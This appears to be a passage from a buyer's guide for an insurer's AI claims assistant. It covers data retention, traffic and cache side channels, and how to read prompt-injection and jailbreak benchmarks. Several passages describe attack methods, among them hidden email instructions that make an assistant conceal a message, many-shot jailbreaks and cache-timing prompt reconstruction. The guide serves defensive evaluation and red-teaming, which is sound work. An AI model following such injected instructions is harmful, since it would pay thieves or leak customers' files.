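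Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works, and a system that deletes each request after answering cannot connect them. Human reviewers can read a conversation only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

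The provider's monitoring also has some value to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some misuse involved stolen business credentials, and such misuse is hard to spot without comparing traffic over time. But many regulated companies could not accept the provider keeping their data.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by changing where the data is stored. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of risk. For zero-retention customers, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account,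 under its own keys.

Both designs give the insurer a new store of sensitive conversations to protect. The provider holds less data, but an intruder in the insurer's cloud account may find a month of prompts in one place, and a court can order the insurer to produce them.

The 30-day retention rule remains the default, although CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests otherwise. Eligible customers can temporarily use zero retention for "their own internal business applications" while Anthropic introduces the new system. On Bedrock, this arrangement runs only through 31 December 2026. An assistant that answers policyholders may not count as internal, so the insurer would need Anthropic to confirm in writing whether it does.

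Terms for these models have changed quickly. In June, AWS required customers to share data with the developer before they could use Fable 5. AWS now keeps the data itself and shares nothing. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model three days after launch, citing a US export-control directive. Customers who had enabled sharing for a whole account then had to revoke a permission they no longer needed. The insurer should save a dated copy of the terms it relied on and check its settings whenever it changes models.

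### Personal accounts and office tools

These business terms don't protect an insurance claim that an employee pastes into a personal chatbot account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that users on consumer plans can allow the company to use their chats to improve its models. A claims handler might have agreed to this years earlier for reasons unrelated to insurance.

A business plan solves the problem of the provider training on company data, but it does not automatically include zero retention. Anthropic excludes the ordinary chat products in its Team and Enterprise plans from zero retention. Its compliance service, which gives administrators records of employees' use, can also store transcripts of Claude Code and Cowork sessions run on staff computers, for six years by default, according to Anthropic. Such long retention may suit an auditor, but a manager who has heard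 that Anthropic deletes everything in 30 days would not expect it.

### When a court overrides the deletion schedule

In 2025 a New York court suspended OpenAI's normal deletion of data for several months. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence of people using ChatGPT to obtain the newspaper's articles. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

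The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and standard API accounts. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. An insurer with a standard API account would have had its customers' conversations preserved because of a dispute it had no part in. If the insurer had used zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no stored conversations to preserve.

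OpenAI objected, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and Wang approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from accounts the news publishers had identified. In a separate ruling, which the district judge upheld in January 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified consumer conversations.

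Providers' retention terms include legal exceptions, so data scheduled for deletion after 30 days may be kept longer. The insurer can ask for prompt notice of any legal order to keep its data, but sending less data protects it better. The assistant can answer a question about burst pipes without the customer's surname or date of birth, and the insurer's software can add her name to the finished letter.

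### What encrypted traffic reveals

Contract terms do not prevent an eavesdropper from watching encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words in each packet but leaves the packet's approximate size and timing visible. Because a model usually streams its reply as it generates it, the sequence of sizes and pauses can reveal the topic of the conversation.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models for Microsoft to see whether trained classifiers could recognise a conversation's topic from packet sizes and timing alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times, and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifiers scored above 97% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations found with the share of alarms that were correct.

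The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. For several models, however, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tried to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among the roughly 2,300 unrelated test questions would cause that drop. A test of that size is too small to establish a false-alarm rate well below one in 10,000, so the projection is fragile. The experiment shows that an eavesdropper can detect the topic, but it is much weaker evidence that one could monitor large numbers of conversations with almost no errors.

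McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes, each on a version of GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect. Adding random padding to each piece of text cut the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time cut it from 98.2% to 94.8%, though grouping tokens worked far better on most other models. Adding decoy packets cut it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined to do so.

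Later research also identified which model produced encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a benchmark that did this with 97.7% balanced accuracy. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extends such tests to identifying the tasks that groups of agents are doing. Speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead, can also leak information. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes research that used the pattern of correct guesses to identify a user's query from a set of 50 with more than 75% accuracy.

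Traffic between the insurer and its provider mixes many customers' conversations, so an eavesdropper there might learn that somebody asked about a flood but not who. The connection to the customer's phone reveals more because it carries only one person's conversation. The provider's padding does not protect that connection if the insurer's website removes the padding and streams the reply word by word. Sending the finished reply in one piece hides the sequence on both connections, but it still reveals the total length and makes the customer wait.

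### What a shared cache reveals

Many prompts begin with the same long instructions. A provider can store the numbers the model computed for that opening, called the key-value cache, and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. This saves computation and lets the reply begin sooner.

If customers share a cache, an attacker can infer from an unusually quick reply that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The attacker can then guess the next few words, check how quickly the reply comes, and repeat. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks of this kind reconstructed victims' prompts with a 100% success rate.

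Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services for the weakness in autumn 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. They compared the second account's waiting times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each. They detected caching at eight providers and sharing between customers at seven. At least five providers made changes after the researchers warned them.

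Customers who connect through a gateway can share a cache even when the provider separates customers who connect directly. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between direct customers. Fahey then repeated the test through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends many customers' requests under its own account, so the providers treated those customers as one organisation. At Groq, every test prompt from one OpenRouter customer produced a cache hit for another, compared with 4.8% at OpenAI. At Fireworks, timing differences gave strong evidence of sharing. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter.

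Fahey used random prompts and did not reconstruct anyone's real data. Even so, an insurer can repeat OpenRouter's mistake internally by routing every department through one gateway and one provider account. An employee in marketing could then test guesses about prompts from human resources. Policyholders would find this harder, because they control only the last part of the context and a cache match has to start at the beginning of it.

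The remedy is to separate cache entries by customer or department. *Governing the KV Cache* does this by including the user's verified identity in the key that locates each entry. *Mirage* (2026) points out that separation makes the model repeat work that customers could otherwise share. The insurer should accept this extra computation for claims data.

### Which governments can reach the data

DeepSeek's online service illustrates the legal risk of hosting abroad. DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China, where the National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without proper consent.

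In the same month as the Italian order, Wiz also found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories. These problems did not affect prompts that companies sent to copies of DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

Foreign government access can be a concern with American providers too. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a provider controls, even when it is stored in another country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. An American parent company remains subject to US law even when prompts are processed in Europe.

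The insurer's lawyers should ask which governments can compel the provider to hand over data, and what it would have to hand over. With zero retention, the provider would have little to hand over from past conversations, but the insurer would be less protected against an order to start recording future ones.

### Shielding data while the model reads it

Confidential computing is meant to stop the host from reading data in use. Special processors encrypt a program's memory or isolate it from the rest of the machine and from the cloud company's administrators. The hardware also produces an attestation, which is a signed measurement of the software it has loaded. The insurer's software checks the attestation before releasing the key to the insurer's data, so a host that swaps in different software does not receive the key.

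This gives more assurance than a contract term because the insurer can check it before every session. But an attestation only identifies the software. It doesn't show that the software handles data safely. If the approved program writes prompts to an outside log, confidential computing will protect the program while it does so. The insurer therefore also needs the source code or an independent review, and a way to confirm that the measurement matches the reviewed version. Even then, packet sizes can reveal topics, and a shared cache inside the protected area can leak information through timing.

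Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat confidential computing. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read encrypted traffic between a server's processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestations, including in a set-up with Nvidia's protected graphics processors. Few cloud employees could attach such a device unnoticed. Confidential computing is therefore a useful defence against a curious administrator or a hacked host, but a poor one against a government that controls the data centre.

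### The logs that self-hosting leaves behind

If the insurer hosts the model itself, the provider no longer receives the data, but the insurer still holds most of the other copies. The inference server may log prompts, depending on its version and settings. Monitoring tools record slow requests, often with their contents, and a crash can write part of the server's memory to disk. If the insurer rents the machine, the cloud company's disk snapshots may preserve all of this data after the engineers delete the originals.

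Self-hosting can therefore be less private than a zero-retention service if nobody manages these records. The insurer needs a deletion date for each log, a short list of people who can read it, and a rule that keeps full prompts out of general monitoring tools. Engineers who need real conversations to investigate faults can keep a small sample in a separate store, with names removed. If several departments share the server, the engineers also have to separate the cache by department themselves.

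### Questions to put to a provider

CX Today advises buyers to ask about metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. The table adds the evidence that should settle each question.

| Question | Evidence that counts |
|---|---|
| Which of our models and features store anything, and for how long? | A dated contract schedule that names them; an error when a test request tries to store data |
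| Do you train on our prompts, replies or feedback? | A contract term that covers all three |
| Who can read our content, and what triggers a review? | The written procedure, and access records we can inspect |
| Where does the model run, and where do copies stay? | Separate contract terms for processing and storage; matching account settings |
| Which subcontractors receive our data? | A list with locations and duties, and advance notice of changes |
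| Who holds the encryption keys? | A test in which we withdraw the key and confirm that stored data becomes unreadable |
| What happens if a court or government demands our data? | A duty to notify us where the law allows; a record of past demands |
| Can another customer's requests share our cache? | A two-account test through the gateway we will use |
| What hides the pattern of streamed replies? | A recording of the encrypted traffic, examined by our engineers |
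| When do deleted records leave your backups? | A stated limit, and an auditor's test of deletion |

An independent audit, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, can show that a provider's controls worked over a period of months. The insurer should check that the report covers the service it is buying, because an audit of the main API may leave out a new agent product.

The insurer's engineers can also test their own systems by sending a claim from an invented customer with an unusual name. They then search every log, feedback record and backup they can reach, once the next day and again after the promised deletion date. The search cannot show what the provider kept, but it may find copies that the insurer did not know it was making.

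## Comparing how well models resist attack

Suppose the insurer has three models left on its shortlist, all with acceptable files and data terms, and wants to know which would be hardest for an attacker to manipulate. Published tests can help, but they need careful reading because correct results for the same model can differ widely. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 2.6% of the time in one test and in 55% of the scenarios in another.

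### Why jailbreaks and injections need separate tests

In a jailbreak test, the user is the attacker. The tester takes requests that the model should refuse from anyone, such as requests for malware, disguises them in various ways and checks whether the model helps. To pass, the model has to recognise harmful content.

In a test of indirect prompt injection, the tester gives the model an ordinary task, hides an instruction in something the model reads while doing it, and checks whether the model follows that instruction. The user has no harmful intent, and the instruction itself may look harmless. In one published scenario, a marketing email contained hidden instructions for an assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of a summary. No developer would train a model to refuse to mark emails as read, so the model can resist only by treating the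 hidden text as part of the email and not as an instruction from the user.

A model can therefore improve on one test while getting worse on the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

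The injection result matters more for the claims assistant because many claims include documents from outsiders and the assistant can release money. The jailbreak result would matter more for a public chatbot with no tools.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. It depends on what testers count as an attempt, how many attempts they allow, which attacks they use and how they judge success.

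*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which the attack success rate depends heavily on whether attempts or submissions are counted. Gray Swan ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several model developers. Participants could try an attack and read the model's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers divided successes by attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

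The published rates also depended on how attacks were judged. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the final reply concealed it from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those attacks also passed the concealment check, so its published rate was 8.5%. An insurer tricked into paying a thief would care more about the 16%, because it loses the money whether or not the model conceals the payment.

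The choice of attacks can change the result even more. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK institute then developed attacks for that model on one set of user tasks and scored them on another. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

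An average can also combine trivial harms with serious ones. In another part of the work, CAISI's attacks succeeded 57% of the time across five malicious tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. Success rates differed widely between tasks, so the insurer should ask for a separate rate for each kind of harm.

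Finally, a short test can miss attacks that succeed when the attacker persists. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes AI testing software, saw its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rise from 4.3% to 78.5% when it ran attacks over several turns of conversation.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each of *n* independent attack attempts has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for the chance of meeting a backdoor's trigger. At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

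The same arithmetic limits what a perfect test result can prove. If the true success rate of attacks is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts will all fail, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A model that resists all 300 could therefore still have a true rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the insurer would need to make 3,000 attempts, and all of them to fail, to bring it down to 0.1%.

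Real attempts are not independent, so the table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* supplies the figures for Opus 4.5. Anthropic published the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. The last row comes from CAISI's five tasks.

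| Model tested | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen scenario is only 43%, because repeated attempts don't help in half the scenarios.

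In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, successful attacks were clustered in certain scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios, compared with about 27 expected if every scenario had the same success rate.

In practice, an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one whom the provider notices and blocks will succeed less often. The insurer should use the formula for a rough estimate, then measure how often attacks succeed within the number of attempts a real attacker could make.

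### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is a good example of a careful test. It covers the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. The testers ran the model as an agent in a simulated workspace, where it used tools to work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. They placed attacks in all three kinds of data, with four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out. They counted an attack as successful even if the agent completed only part of a malicious task.

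The researchers began with 31 attacks from public sources. For each model, malicious task and type of data, they picked the attack that worked best on a development set of scenarios, then measured its success on a separate test set. Picking the attack on the test set would have exaggerated its success, because one of 31 attacks is likely to do well by luck. The method also imitates an attacker who practises on other scenarios first. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

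CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model, test them and keep searching for stronger ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attack than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the closed American models.

The difference between the two results shows the risk of relying on published attacks to test a model. A developer can train a model against publicly available attacks, but an attacker who adapts will also try others. However, the adaptive test covered only one malicious task in one type of data, with five runs, so it does not provide a reliable overall rate for GLM-5.2. It also compared unlike systems, because CAISI left the American models' system-level safeguards on and tested the open-weight models without any.

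CAISI also sent 30 plainly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to work as an agent and develop a software exploit. A buyer who tests only openly malicious requests would miss this weakness.

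How easily someone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards matters less to the insurer than to the public, because a customer or a plumber cannot alter the insurer's copy.

NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reported much larger differences. Agents using DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights locally, so the results do not describe DeepSeek's own online service.

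The ratio of 12 doesn't give the underlying rates, which a buyer needs, and could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. NIST's announcement also promoted American AI and quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Ten months later, the same centre found that a model from another Chinese developer resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models, so the developer's country is a poor substitute for testing the model.

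### What human attackers did to 13 models

Gray Swan's competition used 464 people instead of an automated attacker, with a $40,000 prize pool. In each scenario, the attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, but controlled only one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code file. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they can often try again after seeing how an agent reacts, while the competition allowed only one turn.

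Participants in the competition broke every model. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, so the ranking is less likely to reflect uneven effort. But Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.5, proposed the competition and advised on its design.

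Dziemian and colleagues later ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44–81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A buyer who tests a strong model with attacks that worked on a weak one will therefore overestimate the strong model's resistance.

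One family of nearly identical attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Many individual attacks, however, failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

The rates are out of date because developers have replaced most of the models. Gray Swan has kept running the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. It also describes a newer contest in which participants attack agents as companies deploy them, including the software around the model.

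### The b3 benchmark

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tests the model at one moment in an agent's job, which takes less work than building a full simulation of the agent. Its b3 benchmark freezes the agent partway through the job, inserts an attack into the context, and scores the model's next output from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches what the attacker wanted.

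The team, mainly from the security company Lakera, built ten such applications with three levels of defence. In a game, 947 people produced 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers kept the 210 strongest. They ran these against 34 models, repeating each test five times, for a total of 3,150 scored outputs per model.

The b3 ranking depended on the kind of attack. A model that resisted instructions hidden in documents might do worse when an attacker tried to extract its system prompt or make it call a tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on b3, but the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than Haiku 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition. A buyer should not give much weight to a small gap between two good models.

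Bazinska and colleagues calculated error margins by resampling the repeated answers to each attack. Those margins cover randomness in the model's answers but not the choice of attacks. The researchers checked the effect of that choice separately and found the ranking fairly stable.

The insurer can run b3 itself, but the free version leaves out the strongest attacks. The attacks in the free version scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 attacks in the full benchmark, so a model will look safer on the free version.

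### What developers report about their own models

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives unusually detailed figures. It reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan's later competition, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. It also reports results for an automated attack on coding agents and a set of strong attacks on agents that use a web browser. The table shows results with reasoning on, before Anthropic added system-level safeguards.

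| Model | Gray Swan benchmark: success within 15 attempts | Coding: scenarios broken in 200 attempts each | Browser: scenarios broken in 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 did worst in the first column but best in the other two, so a buyer who looked only at the first would rank it last. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the browser attacks succeeded against it in more than half the scenarios.

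Other developers' models did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on the best of them, Muse Spark, succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any difference in safeguards probably favoured its competitors. However, Anthropic also chose what to include in the comparison it published.

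The coding results may make newer models look more resistant to attack than they are. The automated attacker trained on an earlier set of models, then applied what it learned to the latest ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, that model faced attacks designed for it, while Opus 5 did not.

OpenAI's published figures focus more on jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in resisting malicious users, but the insurer cannot infer from it how Astra responds to an instruction in a plumber's report.

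### Whether capability or reasoning predicts resistance

The evidence only partly supports Sauter's expectation, in *How Much Does Foundation Model Security Matter?*, that attacks will succeed less often as models get better at reasoning. The insurer therefore can't assume that the model that reasons best is also the hardest to attack.

In Gray Swan's competition, models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge tended to have lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and, with only 13 models, could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

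Bazinska and colleagues found a clearer link between security and skill at agent tasks, with large exceptions. The two most capable models ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Model size made no consistent difference.

More capable models sometimes resist attack better than others in the same family. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and 30.4% and 43.9% of the time against the other two versions. The browser results for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 are a counterexample.

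The findings on reasoning also conflict. Most models on b3 were more secure when they reasoned before answering, although two very small ones were less secure. With reasoning on, the success rate of coding attacks against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03%, but that of browser attacks rose from 17.8% to 31.5%. The insurer should test the reasoning setting even if it has already chosen a model.

### Testing the system that customers will use

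A published score applies only to the configuration that was tested. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 blocks more requests because Anthropic deploys it with stricter safeguards, so refusal results for one do not apply to the other.

System-level safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents, which checks incoming data and outgoing actions, cut the number of scenarios that attackers broke from 81 to 1 for Opus 4.8 and from 71 to 0 for Mythos 5. In a separate test of agents that operate a computer's screen, a weaker safeguard that checked only incoming data made little difference. Attackers broke Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 scenarios without it and 8 of 14 with it. An insurer that builds its own assistant on the API may not get the protection Anthropic includes in its browser products.

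Safety instructions in the system prompt can also help. Anthropic found that those on its own chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A company that calls the model directly writes its own system prompt, which may lack equivalent instructions.

Numerical precision is another difference. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. It then checked that the model could reproduce the developer's scores on science and mathematics tests. This was a sensible check for set-up errors, but it would not reveal whether compression had weakened the model's safeguards.

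Hosts of the same open-weight model can also differ in their chat templates and filters. CAISI warns that its results for GLM-5.2 may not hold on Z.ai's service or on other companies' hosts, especially for security. The insurer should run the same attacks on each host it is considering.

The comparison should also use enough attacks. If 4 of 200 succeed on one host and 10 of 200 on another, the difference could easily be due to chance.

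The provider may also treat a tester differently from a customer. OpenAI applies more conservative protections to accounts it considers higher risk. An engineer who sends thousands of attacks from one account might trigger these protections and so test a stricter system than claimants will use. The insurer should agree the test with its provider first and ask whether the protections on its account have changed.

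### Counting wrongful refusals

Testers need to run legitimate requests alongside the attacks, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

Anthropic tests its coding agent on both malicious requests and legitimate ones that resemble them. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and completed 91.55% of the legitimate ones, while Opus 5 refused 89.00% and completed 99.82%. Opus 5 is probably the better choice for a company's own security team, because its completion rate for legitimate requests was about eight percentage points higher, while its refusal rate for malicious ones was only about three points lower.

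Wrongful refusals can do harm in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its July break-in. According to TechNode (2026), models that OpenAI was testing carried out the attack.

Injection tests need a similar check. A cautious assistant might stop work whenever a document contains anything like an instruction, but real invoices routinely contain instructions, such as "please pay within 14 days to the account below". The insurer should measure how often the assistant finishes the customer's job correctly, both with and without an attack in the documents.

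### A test plan for the shortlist

The insurer can run a useful comparison in a few weeks with two engineers and someone who knows claims work. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point, not a standard.

1. **List the harms.** Choose about five outcomes that would really hurt, such as paying a thief, revealing another customer's file or telling a customer wrongly that her policy excludes burst pipes. For each one, list the ways an attack could arrive, including the customer's message, an attachment, a page in the document store and a database field.

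2. **Write the scenarios.** Five harms and four routes give 20 combinations. Write three versions of each, keep 20 scenarios for practice and reserve 40 for scoring. Use invented customers and fake payment tools.

3. **Fix the configuration.** Record the model version, host, precision, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting and filters. Use contexts as long as the real ones, because long runs of examples can weaken a model's refusals. If the insurer plans to fine-tune the model, test the fine-tuned version, since training can damage safeguards.

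4. **Prepare the attacks.** Start with public attacks, then give testers the same number of hours to develop new ones against each model on the practice scenarios. Without equal effort, the model that annoyed the testers least may look the safest. Choose the ten best attacks for each model before opening the scored scenarios.

5. **Run and judge.** Run each attack five times in each scored scenario, which makes 2,000 runs per model. Let a program check actions, such as whether the assistant called the payment tool with the thief's account number. Have a claims handler check false answers, including a sample that an automated judge has passed. Count a harmful action as a success even if the assistant tells the customer about it.

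6. **Test ordinary work.** Run at least 300 genuine types of request, with names removed. Include fire investigators' reports, medical details and invoices that contain normal payment instructions. Record refusals and unfinished jobs separately.

7. **Test the safeguards.** Repeat the attacks with the insurer's own filters and permissions switched on. Give the testers time to attack those as well, since an attack that beats the model may fail against the filter and the other way round.

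8. **Compare the results by harm.** For each model, report the share of attempts that succeeded, the number of scenarios broken and the share of ordinary jobs completed.

The 2,000 runs come from only 40 scenarios, so they are not 2,000 independent trials. If no attack breaks any of the 40, up to about 7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. Evaluators should calculate error margins by resampling whole scenarios, not single runs.

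The insurer should decide before the test what would rule a model out. For example, it might reject any model that reveals another customer's file and choose among the rest by how well they do ordinary work. It should keep the scored scenarios private and reuse them when the provider updates the model.

### Signs of a misleading leaderboard

A perfect score may mean that the test has become too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Anthropic stopped reporting one of Gray Swan's older benchmarks because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

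A 100% attack success rate can also be misleading. Fortune (2025) reported in February that DeepSeek-R1 had failed all 50 jailbreak prompts in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The sample was small, but 50 failures out of 50 are strong evidence of a very high failure rate on similar prompts. The test did not cover injection attacks, so the result should not be applied to them.

A ranking is unfair to a model if some of the attacks were developed against it but not against the others, so it helps to check where the attacks came from. Anthropic says the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gray Swan's benchmark is not comparable with the others, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

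Cyber capability scores measure how well a model attacks other systems, but people often mistake them for measures of how well it resists attack. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the open-weight model Kimi K3 outperformed the older GLM-5.2 at developing exploits and attacking a simulated network. The assessment has no hijacking test, so a buyer who wants to replace GLM-5.2 with Kimi K3 would have to run one.

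## How examples in the prompt change the risk

The claims assistant's prompt includes four old claims, each with a good reply, before the customer's message. Few-shot examples like these can improve its letters without further training. But anyone who can influence the examples can also affect the letters, and an example taken from a real claim puts one customer's data into another customer's conversation.

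### How examples steer a model

If the context contains four claims, each followed by a short reply quoting the policy, the most likely text after a fifth claim is another short reply quoting the policy. The model follows this pattern without any change to its weights.

The examples change the model's internal calculations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a growing number of harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, before the same harmful request and tracked the activations of two small open-weight models. After one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests, which the models refuse. They drifted as the number of examples grew, and after 16 they resembled those for harmless requests. The paper attributes this to each example acting roughly like a small step of fine-tuning that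 lasts for one answer, though the mathematics is an approximation that holds only for small steps.

Nothing in this process checks who wrote an example or whether its answer is right. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) cites earlier research in which the format of examples mattered more than their correctness. A wrong reply in the insurer's house style may therefore influence the model nearly as much as a correct one.

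### Who writes the examples

If claims staff write the examples and store them with the system prompt, an attacker needs an insider's access to change them. Staff can read the whole set in ten minutes and test it once.

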